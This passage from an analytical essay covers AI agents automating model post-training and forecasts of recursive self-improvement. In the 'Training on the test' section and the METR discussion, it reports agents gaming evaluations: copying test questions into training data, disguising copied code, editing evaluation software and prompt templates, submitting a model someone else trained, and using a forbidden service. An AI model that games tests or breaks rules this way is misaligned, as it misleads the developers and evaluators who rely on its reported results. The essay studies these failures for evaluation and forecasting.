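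Epoch AI says the combined score reflects broad competence at post-training. The score shows that an agent can handle several kinds of target, but no agent had to produce one model that was good at all seven. A developer could already use such an agent to prepare a small model that only reads suppliers' invoices. To add invoice reading to a general assistant, the developer would also have to check that the assistant hadn't forgotten other skills and could combine them with the new one.

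### Scores since March

Agents have improved quickly. The table includes results from version 1.1 of the benchmark and from tests in *Training LLM Agents to Automate LLM Post-Training with RSI-Dojo* (Gao, Yu and colleagues, 2026). The last column shows how much of the gap between the base models and the developers' versions each agent closed.

| Agent | Results from | Score | Share of the gap closed |
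|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Original paper | 9.9 | 6% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | Original paper | 17.1 | 22% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Original paper | 23.2 | 36% |
| GPT-5.5 | Version 1.1 | 27.2 | 45% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Version 1.1 | 28.6 | 48% |
| Kimi K3 | Version 1.1 | 32.0 | 56% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Version 1.1 | 33.8 | 60% |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | Gao and colleagues | 36.4 | 66% |

The benchmark's team made cheating harder in version 1.1, so scores from the two versions aren't strictly comparable, and newer models may do better. But the best agents now score above the roughly 30% that Rank and colleagues thought formatting and instruction-following could explain. They expected agents to need distillation from stronger models, reinforcement learning or new methods to score much higher than that.

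In 10 of its 28 jobs, DeepSeek's agent used distillation, in which a larger model teaches the small one. It did this mostly for health advice and creative writing, where there is no single right answer to imitate. GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5 never used distillation. The benchmark allows it, though Gao and colleagues note that it may be a fairly simple way to raise scores. Distillation can also help a laboratory catch up with stronger models, but a laboratory training the strongest model has no stronger one to learn from. It can still combine its own specialist models.

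In the March results, agents made little use of reinforcement learning, which Karpathy credited with most of the progress of 2025. Only Claude agents tried it, always after supervised fine-tuning. Sonnet 4.6 used it in 33% of its jobs and Opus 4.6 in 3%. Agents had only ten hours on one chip, which is little time for the thousands of attempts that reinforcement learning involves, so the limits of the test may explain the low use better than a lack of skill.

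Many agents stopped before their time ran out, some after two or three hours. When Rank and colleagues offered 20 hours, agents often stopped well before the tenth. The *PostTrainBench* website lists separate results for GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5 in which a person told the agent to continue each time it stopped early. Scores also depended on the harness. GPT-5.1 Codex Max scored 19.7% in OpenAI's own harness but 7.7% in an open-source one, barely above the untrained models.

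### Trial and error at full scale

Many of the agents' training runs also bring no improvement. In the tests by Gao and colleagues, GPT-5.5 completed 522 training runs across the 28 jobs, but only 108 (21%) improved on what it had so far. DeepSeek's agent used 202 runs, of which 98 (49%) improved the result.

Failed runs hardly matter when each costs a few dollars. But a full training run on 3,000 tasks with a leading model costs about $1.44 million at Mechanize's price for compute. At GPT-5.5's success rate, each improvement would take about five runs and cost $7 million, while at DeepSeek's rate it would cost $3 million. A developer would avoid most of that expense by trying ideas on small models first, as human researchers do. However, some problems appear only in large models or long runs, and the benchmark can't measure how well agents would anticipate them.

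### Teaching a model to train models

Running a training project is itself a skill, so developers can try to add it like any other. Gao and colleagues did this with RSI-Dojo, a collection of 281 training jobs in the style of PostTrainBench. They built it with a largely automatic process:

1. A program collected papers from the last three years of seven AI conferences, along with tasks from an existing testing platform. An agent kept those with a usable dataset or test, which left 547 candidates.
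2. An agent found each dataset, installed the software and confirmed that the test ran. After the removal of very small datasets, 315 tasks remained.
3. Filters removed tasks with unstable grading. They also removed tasks on which GPT-5-mini didn't beat a small base model by at least 10 points, and tasks that both models found very easy or very hard.

This is good evidence that AI can build practice tasks in large numbers when the raw materials exist. But the filters can't catch every fault. A test that rejects some correct answers may still run reliably and separate a strong model from a weak one, as many of the faulty tests in SWE-bench Verified probably did.

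Gao and colleagues then had leading models attempt the jobs, with a limit of five hours each. They kept 324 sessions, split them into 1,240 training examples and used these to fine-tune two open models from the Chinese company Alibaba. The PostTrainBench score of the model with 35 billion weights rose from 13.08 to 29.95, slightly above GPT-5.5's 27.80 under the same conditions. The score of the model with 9 billion weights rose from 7.72 to 16.46.

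Much of the improvement came from learning to complete training runs. Before fine-tuning, the larger model had at least one successful run in only 15 of the 28 jobs. The others often failed because its scripts didn't work. Afterwards it had a successful run in all 28, and it improved the target model in 26, up from 11. It also learned to check whether the target model could end its answers. A model that can't do this keeps writing after it has given the right answer, so fixing the problem can raise its score quickly.

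The choice of examples made a large difference. Gao and colleagues removed sessions in which the agent worked badly, for example by changing settings repeatedly without looking at what had gone wrong. They also removed sessions that didn't improve the target model. They compared the two filters on PostTrainBench-Lite, a shorter test with 12 jobs that scores agents by how much of the gap they close:

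| Sessions used for fine-tuning | Score on PostTrainBench-Lite |
|---|---|
| None | 5.8 |
| Those that improved the target model | 26.1 |
| Those with sound working methods | 30.7 |
| Those that met both conditions | 53.3 |

It makes sense that both filters helped, since a flawed process can succeed by luck and a careful one can still fail. The test had only 12 jobs, so the exact sizes of the differences are uncertain.

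The filters also removed almost all the examples for RSI-Dojo's many difficult mathematics tasks, because the leading models rarely improved a target model on those tasks. The fine-tuned model remained weak at competition mathematics. GRPO similarly gets no training signal from a task when all 64 attempts fail. Automatic training of this kind will extend a skill most easily where AI systems already succeed some of the time.

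RSI-Dojo does not show a model improving itself, because the 35-billion-weight model learned from the work of other models and then trained models with at most 4 billion weights. Gao and colleagues state that they haven't had their model train a better successor to itself. To improve itself in this way, the model would have to make a model of its own size better at training models, and that successor would have to do the same.

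The method also depends on published tests. Almost a third of the 281 tasks are general question answering, while finance is one of the smaller groups. A developer could extend the method to financial modelling by adding published spreadsheet benchmarks. But a developer who searched conference papers for tests of running a restaurant would find little except tests of parts of the job, such as forecasting demand.

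### Choosing data and obtaining it

Agents put much of their effort into data. In the March results they rarely switched training methods, but Opus 4.6 often wrote three to eight or more versions of its training script for one job, changing the data, the format and the settings. The model fine-tuned by Gao and colleagues chose two public mathematics collections for GSM8K, filtered them and continued training at a slower pace. In other successful runs, it adjusted the training examples based on the questions the target model still got wrong.

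Several recent systems organise this search. Gao and colleagues describe DataMaster, which arranges different ways of preparing the data as branches of a tree. When it finds a useful dataset, it shares it with the other branches, and it records what worked so that later attempts can build on it. This should reduce repeated mistakes like those of GPT-5.4, which ran many small experiments on a few hundred examples each and improved its result in only 19% of them.

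In these jobs, agents mostly had to choose among data that people had already published. Gao and colleagues made the choice easier by downloading suitable datasets in advance, including some that other agents had used in earlier runs. Their fine-tuned models had no search tool, so the 29.95 is weak evidence about whether the model could have found the data on its own.

An agent can also write its own training examples. For health advice, Opus 4.5 invented questions from patients with headaches and wrote suitable replies. This works when the agent knows the subject much better than the model it is training, as Opus 4.5 did here, but adds little when the agent also lacks the knowledge.

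Agents in SkillsBench did worse with instruction files they had written themselves, but a training agent can test each batch of examples and discard those that don't help. This testing requires a grader. PostTrainBench gave its agents one at the start, so they did not have to decide what good health advice is or write the rubric for it.

### Training on the test

An agent that controls the training data can raise a model's score without teaching it the skill. In a later round of checks by Rank and colleagues, the judge flagged 23 cases, across five agents, of training on test material or using a forbidden model. Some agents copied the test questions into the training data. Others wrote new examples modelled closely on the questions the target model had failed. After repeated failures, one agent submitted a model that someone else had trained.

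Opus 4.6 accounted for 12 of the cases in its 84 runs. Eight were on the programming test, where it had only 12 runs, so it broke the rules in two thirds of those runs if no run was counted twice. In one case it renamed the copied functions, which made the copying harder to spot. Rank and colleagues suggest that more capable agents are better at finding such shortcuts. Their results only partly support this, since Gemini 3.1 Pro came second overall, with 21.6%, and had no violations.

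The judge is an AI system and can miss cheating or report cheating that didn't happen. Some cases may also have been accidental, as when Opus 4.6 used a public dataset that contained problems derived from the test. The score is misleading whether or not the agent meant to cheat.

Agents had more trouble following the rules in long sessions. GPT-5.1 Codex Max was allowed to use OpenAI's paid service for grading but not for producing training data. About two and a half hours into one run, it noted the restriction and looked for other data. After several more hours of failed training, it used the service to write training examples anyway. Rank and colleagues think the rule had probably dropped out of the model's context window. A developer can prevent this by blocking the service instead of relying on a written rule.

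Agents have also interfered with the test. In early trials, one agent changed the evaluation software to raise its score. According to the *PostTrainBench* changelog, the team later repeated runs for five agents because agents had edited the template that turns each question into a prompt.

When an agent reports that its training improved a model, the report is weak evidence until someone else confirms it. If an agent claims to have raised a model's success rate on financial modeling tasks from 50% to 90%, the developer should test the model on private workbooks the agent has never seen, using a grader it can't change. The developer should repeat the test with fresh workbooks after several rounds, because an agent that sees its score each time can gradually fit the training to the test without reading it. Someone has to produce those workbooks, so faster training increases the demand for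 trustworthy tests.

### Training runs inside OpenAI

Small models on one chip are far from the systems that laboratories sell, but OpenAI has given one example on a larger scale. According to The Decoder, an OpenAI researcher used a short, fairly vague prompt to have GPT-5.6 Sol post-train Luna, a smaller model in the same family. The prompt told Sol to find the right training configurations, choose suitable chips, start the training script and check that everything was running. Kathy Shi of OpenAI said a team of senior researchers might have done this work before, and that an automated researcher now felt "pretty close".

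The instructions describe a narrower job than her comment implies. They refer to a script and configurations, so OpenAI's staff had probably already built most of the process and chosen the data and graders. Starting a large training run and keeping it going is closer to operating a training process than to designing one, but it still takes skill, and automating it would let a laboratory do more runs at once.

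Sol also scored 16 points higher than GPT-5.5 on OpenAI's internal tests, which are based on real AI research. Because the tests are private, outsiders can't tell how much of a researcher's job those points represent. However, OpenAI's formal assessment, the *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), concludes that none of the three GPT-5.6 models reaches the company's "High" threshold for AI self-improvement, although it treats all three as High in cybersecurity and in biological and chemical risk.

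An outside assessment reached a compatible conclusion. METR (2026), an organisation that tests how long a task AI systems can complete, did not believe that Sol would enable fully automated AI research and development. It relied partly on other scores OpenAI had shared and on the general trend, because its own measurement was too uncertain. After discarding the attempts in which Sol had cheated, METR had no data left for several of its most informative long tasks. It estimated that Sol could handle tasks 71 hours long, with a 95% confidence interval from 13 to 11,400 hours. Even detected cheating can therefore leave evaluators unable to tell how capable a system is.

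Both assessments are from the summer of 2026, and OpenAI has released stronger models since. A more useful demonstration would be to have one of these newer models train a model in a skill that no public benchmark covers, such as planning a restaurant's menu, and leave it to find the data and write the grader. Experts could then judge menus without knowing which ones the trained model had produced, and separate tests could check whether it had kept its older skills.

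## What this means for forecasts of AI progress

If AI systems took over all the human work of adding a skill, the skill would arrive sooner, but a training run would still need the same time on the chips, and some results would still take months to arrive. The time saved therefore depends on how much of the delay comes from human work.

### What faster labour changes

Suppose, with invented numbers, that adding a skill takes 6 weeks of labour, 2 weeks of computing and 4 weeks of waiting for results. If AI systems make the labour ten times faster, the total falls from 12 weeks to 6.6:

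**New total = 6 ÷ 10 + 2 + 4 = 6.6 weeks**

The skill arrives 1.8 times as fast. If the results take 26 weeks, as they might in a restaurant, the total falls from 34 weeks to 28.6, so the skill arrives only 1.2 times as fast. Even if the labour took no time, the skill would take 6 weeks in the first case and 28 in the second.

Faster labour helps more when a laboratory adds many skills in parallel. Suppose ten teams each have ten skills to add, and each team starts on its next skill while the computing and waiting for the previous one continue. At the old speed, each team needs 60 weeks of labour, and its final results arrive 6 weeks later, at week 66. With labour ten times faster, the teams finish in 12 weeks, because the labour takes 6 weeks and the computing and waiting for the final skill still take another 6.

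Chips then become the limit. The faster teams would have about 33 training runs going at once, while the slower teams never had more than ten. If the laboratory has enough chips for only ten at a time, the 100 runs take 20 weeks and the whole project takes 24.6 weeks.

| What the laboratory adds | Wait for results | Total at the old speed | Total with labour ten times faster | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
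| One skill | 4 weeks | 12 weeks | 6.6 weeks | 1.8 |
| One skill | 26 weeks | 34 weeks | 28.6 weeks | 1.2 |
| 100 skills, plenty of chips | 4 weeks | 66 weeks | 12 weeks | 5.5 |
| 100 skills, plenty of chips | 26 weeks | 88 weeks | 34 weeks | 2.6 |
| 100 skills, ten runs at a time | 4 weeks | 66 weeks | 24.6 weeks | 2.7 |
| 100 skills, ten runs at a time | 26 weeks | 88 weeks | 46.6 weeks | 1.9 |

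Combining the skills in one model would take extra time at the end. The totals also assume that every skill works after one round. If the restaurant skill needed four rounds, it would take 136 weeks at the old speed and 114 with faster labour. A system that needed only one round would finish in 34 weeks, even at the old speed. For skills with slow feedback, reducing the experience a system needs saves far more time than speeding up the labour.

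### Forethought's route to a fast forecast

Forethought expects AI systems to find a way of learning that needs much less experience. Its argument has four steps:

1. AI systems automate AI research.
2. They improve AI software faster and faster on roughly the same chips, which Forethought calls a software intelligence explosion. One result is a learning algorithm at least as sample-efficient as a person.
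3. That algorithm, although developed on digital tasks, also works for real jobs.
4. AI companies collect data on those jobs, and within about a year of the explosion AI learns to do most of the work in competitive industries.

The explosion starts roughly when a company's AIs, working without people, would make as much research progress as its human researchers would without modern AI. People and AIs are good at different things, so Forethought guesses that together they might supply ten times as much research labour as the people alone. It roughly estimates that labour accounts for about half of software progress and computing for the rest. Ten times the labour would then make software progress about 3 times faster (10^0.5 ≈ 3.2) and AI progress as a whole about 2 times faster.

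These figures are similar to the 1.8 in the example with one skill, but the two formulas diverge as labour grows. With a hundred times as much labour, software progress is 10 times faster under Forethought's formula, while under the other formula a 12-week skill still arrives less than twice as fast. Forethought's formula assumes that more research labour can partly make up for scarce chips, for instance by designing better experiments, while the other assumes that it can't.

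Whether progress keeps accelerating depends on how quickly good ideas become harder to find. Eth and Davidson (2025), in *Will AI R&D Automation cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, compared the growth in AI software's efficiency with the growth in the research effort behind it. They found that efficiency had probably grown faster, which in their model means that each advance hastens the next. They accept that experiments need chips and that training each new generation can take months, but they expect better algorithms to shorten both the experiments and the training. This is a fair reply about computing time, but better algorithms would not shorten the 26 weeks of waiting in the restaurant.

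Each step of Forethought's argument combines some evidence with a judgement:

| Step | Evidence | Judgement |
|---|---|---|
| AI automates AI research | Agents can already run small training projects, as PostTrainBench showed | They will also learn to choose good research questions |
| Research yields a sample-efficient learner | The human brain shows that one is possible | AI systems will find one during the explosion |
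| The learner works for real jobs | Some algorithms have worked in several very different fields | One developed on digital tasks will need little experience in a restaurant |
| AI learns most competitive work within about a year | A thousand people could record centuries of work in months | Enough firms will share their data, and AI will learn from them quickly |

Forethought itself thinks data shortages could significantly delay the first step. There is plenty of code to learn from but much less data that demonstrates research taste, the sense of which experiments are worth running. If reinforcement learning keeps generalising poorly, developers may have to build training material for most parts of AI research. Starting the explosion would then depend on adding skills one at a time, even if the explosion later produced a general learner.

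For the second step, Forethought lists four routes: improving training itself, improving in-context learning, producing better artificial data, or finding an entirely new approach. It expects some combination to work, but isn't sure that training from scratch will ever be as sample-efficient as people are. Current models learn from 100,000 to a million times as many tokens as a person processes in a lifetime. In Dwarkesh Podcast's *The data black hole at the center of AI*, Patel doubts that training has become much more sample-efficient in recent years, and thinks developers have mostly added more and better data. In-context learning has a better record, at least in games like those of ARC-AGI-3.

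The third step relies on learning algorithms carrying over to new fields better than trained networks do. AlphaZero and the transformer have each worked in several fields, but this doesn't show that an algorithm which learns quickly in one field will learn quickly in another. Forethought proposes a direct test in which researchers would develop an algorithm on coding and mathematics, then measure how fast it learns accounting software, the online game World of Warcraft or an awkward government computer system. Learning all of these quickly would be good evidence that the algorithm could also learn an office job, but weaker evidence that it could learn to run a restaurant, where results take months.

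The year in the fourth step is explicitly a guess, and it depends on firms agreeing to share their data. In Forethought's example of how they might fail to agree, three sandwich companies each make $1 a year. If all three sell their data to an AI company, the industry makes $9. If only two sell, it makes $5, so the third can demand the $4 that its data would add. An equal share of the $9 is $3, so each company does better by holding out. Forethought isn't sure how realistic the example is.

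### Two delays, and why acceleration might survive them

During an intelligence explosion, AI systems would invent techniques that no person has written about. Today's models understand the transformer from millions of tutorials, discussions and programs, and they would have learned much less from a single paper. If an AI invented a replacement, only a few AI-written reports would describe it. A model that needs many examples would understand it poorly, so an AI could fall back below human level at research because its own discoveries had made its training data out of date. It could write the missing tutorials itself, but that takes computing power, and models often learn less well from artificial text than from human writing. Forethought calls this burden a "paradigm tax".

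The other delay comes from data quality. Developers can now improve training data by filtering out bad examples or paying experts for good ones. Once models are better than the experts, someone has to construct better examples than any that exist. An AI could do this by thinking about a problem for much longer than usual and training on the result, or by building tasks that are hard to solve but easy to check. Forethought thinks both methods would work, but more slowly than copying experts does now.

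It predicts that these delays will slow progress, but that progress will still accelerate. Suppose getting from human-level to somewhat superhuman AI would take 4 months, and reaching superintelligence would take 1 more. If the delays make each stage 50% longer, the stages take 6 months and 1.5 months. The second stage still takes a quarter as long as the first.

This conclusion depends on the delays multiplying every stage by about the same factor. If each stage also needed a fixed three months of training or real-world tests, the stages would take 7 months and 4 months, and no later stage could take less than three. Forethought makes a good case that missing tutorials and missing experts are proportional delays, because an AI that is better at research should also be better at producing its own training material. It judges that they are unlikely to make the explosion take more than twice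 as long, but has no measurements to support this. It also points out that training data in many areas have already come close to expert level, perhaps without any slowdown in software progress.

Forethought's conclusion also covers only data. Some new algorithms bring large gains only when developers train bigger models on more chips. Forethought says that if software progress would be half as fast with a fixed amount of training compute, this could very plausibly block a software intelligence explosion altogether. Its earlier research note, *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), ranks the shortage of chips for experiments among the strongest objections to an explosion. A forecaster can therefore accept the whole argument about data and still not expect an explosion.

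### Could a poor learner invent a good one?

Patel finds the second step very implausible because the automated researchers would lack a child's ability to learn. He compares the plan to the joke about a shop that loses money on every sale but hopes to make up the losses by selling more.

Forethought agrees that the first automated researchers will learn less efficiently than people. It expects them to compensate with their numbers, speed and knowledge, while human colleagues keep doing the parts of the research that have little data. That is reasonable, but it means people would still limit the pace for a while. If people did 1 of the 6 weeks of labour on a project, making the other 5 weeks ten times faster would cut the total to 1.5 weeks, rather than the 0.6 weeks it would take if all the labour sped up.

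A reader of Forethought's essay raised a more specific version of the objection, arguing that research taste has to keep up with a changing field, so a researcher who learns slowly will soon rely on outdated judgement. The reader thought there was a good chance that progress couldn't accelerate on fixed hardware until AI learned about as efficiently as people. Forethought already concedes part of this with its "paradigm tax". Whether AI systems that are still poor learners can accelerate progress despite that tax is disputed, and nobody has tested it.

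### Reed's objection about real-world experience

Even an excellent learner needs something to learn from. In *The Goodhart Singularity*, Reed (2026) argues that automating AI research won't quickly produce superintelligence in other fields. The title refers to Goodhart's law, the principle that a measure stops being a good measure when it becomes a target. Reed expects an isolated AI to raise its test scores without improving as much at the work the tests represent.

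Reed starts from the claim that a system gets good at most things only by practising them. For most jobs, AI companies have plenty of advice and commentary but no record of people doing the work. Greater sample efficiency doesn't help when there are no data at all. Simulation doesn't solve the problem either, because an AI that doesn't understand a job can't tell whether its simulation is accurate. In business, customers reveal what they want by buying things, so information about whether they want a new product doesn't exist until someone offers it to them. In a footnote, Reed says that the only useful test of whether a new model runs a restaurant better is to have it open one.

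He is right that no amount of thinking in a data centre will reveal how a particular town will react to a new menu, but that concerns what the system knows on its first day. A good restaurateur who moves to a new town doesn't know the customers either, and learns about them over the following months. Forethought's argument requires only that the system learn about as fast as that person, and it includes a period of learning from real jobs.

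Reed replies that a laboratory can't tell which learning algorithm is best without testing it on a varied set of real problems. This is less convincing, because the laboratory can measure how quickly a system learns unfamiliar software or games, as ARC Prize does. But such a test can't show that the system would learn quickly from customers.

Reed also doubts that collecting real-world data would be quick. In Transformer's *A data bottleneck could slow the superintelligence race*, he says that even if every employee of the chipmaker TSMC recorded and narrated their work, an AI company would need months of recordings to begin. He says the first attempt at training would fail, and researchers would need time to learn how to use this new kind of data. He expects many such small delays to add several years.

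Self-driving cars are the best precedent for his view. A teenager can learn to drive in about 20 hours, but self-driving cars took decades. Transformer cites a case study by the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, who found that this was because safety and practical problems limited how quickly each version could learn from the last. The comparison is a poor guide to financial modelling, because a faulty spreadsheet in a practice environment harms nobody. Running a restaurant is somewhere in between, since a bad menu loses customers and mistakes with allergens can kill.

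### Better practice environments and the trend

Forecasters often start by extending a trend, such as the growth in the length of tasks that AI can complete. They then have to decide whether better training material will push progress above that trend. In *Trust me bro, just one more RL scale up* (Redwood Research, 2025), Greenblatt argued that it probably won't. He thought developers had been improving their practice environments for some time, so the trend already included much of the benefit.

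Suppose a score rises by 15 points a year and better environments account for 5 of them. If environments improve at the same pace next year, the forecast is still a 15-point rise. Adding 5 more points for the expected improvement would count it twice. A higher forecast would be justified only if environments improved faster than before, without taking effort away from something else that was working equally well.

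Greenblatt doesn't rule out breakthroughs. He counts perhaps two in about twenty years that clearly broke the trend: large-scale deep learning and the pretraining of language models. That suggests about one every ten years. If breakthroughs come at random at that rate, there is about a 26% chance of at least one in any three years. The chance is 35% at one every seven years, which he also considers reasonable, and 14% at one every twenty.

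He also considered whether AIs would start building good environments for themselves and set off a feedback loop. He expected this to develop gradually, because AIs would help people build mediocre environments long before they could build excellent ones alone. He guessed that AIs might need 80% reliability on tasks that take a person 24 hours before they could build environments mostly alone, and that this might be three years away. It may happen sooner, since Gao and colleagues have already built RSI-Dojo largely automatically, though from datasets and tests that people had published. His point about double counting doesn't depend on when AIs reach that level.

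### How strong the feedback is

To expect acceleration, a forecaster needs evidence that better AI speeds up AI research by enough to outweigh the growing difficulty of finding improvements. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, tried to put numbers on this. In their model, progress accelerates without any growth in human labour or computing power if:

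**Return to research × effect of capability on research effort × effect of software efficiency on capability > 1**

- The return to research is the growth rate of software efficiency divided by the growth rate of research effort. Both seem to have roughly tripled each year, so the return is about 1.
- Software efficiency is a measure of how little computing power it takes to train a model of a given ability. Cunningham and colleagues estimate its effect on capability at 6.5, using a scale based on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI).
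- The effect of capability on research effort therefore has to be more than 1 ÷ 6.5, or about 0.15. In other words, each extra ECI point has to raise research effort by at least 15%.

Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point higher than Opus 4.7, so to meet the threshold, switching to it would have to make Anthropic's research about 15% more productive. To estimate the actual effect, Cunningham and colleagues looked at the 16-point rise from Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025, to Opus 4.8. At the start of that period, AI's benefit to engineers was not clearly above zero. More recently, Anthropic's engineers reported that Claude made them four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9% per point, compounded. That is well below the 15% threshold, which would have required roughly a ninefold gain over the same 16 points.

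The estimate changes a lot under different readings of the same survey:

| Assumption | Gain in research effort per ECI point |
|---|---|
| The fourfold gain came evenly over 16 points | 9% |
| All of it came in the last 8 points | 19% |
| It came evenly, but labour is only half of research effort | 4% |
| It came in the last 8 points, and labour is half of research effort | 9% |

Only the first row is from Cunningham and colleagues. They say the fourfold figure is very likely too high and the effect is probably growing. The average therefore suggests that feedback has not been strong enough over the whole period, but it can't show how strong feedback is now. In a note published by METR (2026), two of the authors call the calibration "very loose" and say they can't rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

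Acceleration could also stop early. Suppose a training run divides its computing equally between two processes, and AI can improve only one of them. Making that process ten times as efficient cuts the total computing needed from 100 units to 55, and no further improvement to it can bring the total below 50. Cunningham and colleagues call such temporary accelerations "growth spurts". Interconnects' *Lossy self-improvement* likewise predicts that friction will keep the long-run trend closer to a straight line than to an exponential curve.

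A spurt may be hard to recognise while it is happening. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) uses a separate model to show that progress can be rapid without reinforcing itself, and that it can start to reinforce itself before anyone notices an acceleration. A laboratory that adds a hundred skills in a year may therefore have done so just by spending more on data.

A forecast for a particular skill depends most on whether the acceleration is narrow or broad. Cunningham and colleagues separate the abilities that improve AI research from those that are useful in the wider economy. The feedback loop needs only the first kind, so AI could become much better at optimising code while improving only slowly at managing restaurants. The researchers think a narrow acceleration is more likely in the near term, especially in work that a program can check. But they add that a narrow system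 might make progress broad by discovering a sample-efficient algorithm, and Forethought's forecast relies on this happening.

### AI's skills are not fixed

Forecasters should allow for AI gaining new skills, even when its progress speeds up in only a few areas. Michael Dickens argues for this in *Don't Treat AI's Skillset as Static* (Philosophical Multicore, 2026). In 2021, AI could write only short pieces of code and couldn't reliably do arithmetic. By August 2026 it was settling old mathematical conjectures every week, though nearly always by finding a counterexample. Most of its impressive abilities are in fields where it was almost useless five years earlier, so the simplest extrapolation is that it will keep gaining new skills.

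Dickens is sceptical of plans that give AI the tasks it does well today and reserve the rest for people, especially plans that will take several years. His example is people who learned to write unusually effective prompts in 2023, a skill that lost most of its value within about two years. A restaurant group that designs its whole business around an AI that can plan rotas but not menus could make the same mistake.

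This is a good argument against assuming that a skill AI lacks now will always be missing. We can't use it to predict which skill will come next, and Dickens doesn't claim to know. The record also gives little evidence about whether AI learns in general or developers add skills one at a time, because both would produce a growing list of abilities. Code and mathematics, his main examples, are unusually easy to practise and grade, so they are a good precedent for financial modelling but a weaker one for running a restaurant.

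### What separates fast forecasts from slow ones

Published forecasts differ in what they predict and in when the clock starts:

| Source | Forecast | Main assumption |
|---|---|---|
| Forethought | AI learns most work in competitive industries within about a year of a software intelligence explosion | The new learner needs no more experience than a person, and companies can collect it in months |
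| Patel | Human-level learning on the job perhaps 5 to 10 years after the first versions, and AGI within a decade or two of December 2025 | Laboratories improve learning on the job step by step |
| Reed | Automated research doesn't quickly lead to superintelligence in other fields | Most fields need slow and expensive practice in the real world |

Economic models can also predict fast growth. In *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026) ran a simple simulation in which AI fully automates software research and 5% of the work in other sectors. It reached a singularity, meaning that growth became unlimited, within six years. Because the simulation takes the automation as given, forecasters can't use it to predict when AI will acquire the necessary skills.

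Transformer traces the dispute between the two sides to how much real-world data an AI needs in order to learn. If both sides agree that AI systems automate AI research at the start of 2028 and that the explosion lasts a year, and AI then takes another year to learn most competitive work, it finishes at the start of 2030. If data problems double the length of the explosion, which is about the most Forethought expects, the date moves to 2031. If the explosion still lasts one year but AI then needs five years of experience in real jobs, the date is 2034. If it needs twenty, the date is 2049. Transformer gives both figures as examples of what sceptics expect.

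Forecasters who doubt that there will be an explosion have another reason to predict a late date, because they expect a better learner to arrive at the ordinary pace of research. Patel's forecast is mostly like this. He expects AI companies to earn hundreds of billions of dollars by 2030 without having automated all knowledge work. He also expects diminishing returns from learning at work. The first thousand copies of an AI consultant would learn a lot from their clients, and the next thousand would learn less.

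Forecasts of when AI will do financial modelling reliably hardly depend on this disagreement, because developers can already train that skill separately. Even someone who accepts Reed's whole argument could expect it well before 2034. But that person should predict a much later date than Forethought would for AI that can run a restaurant.
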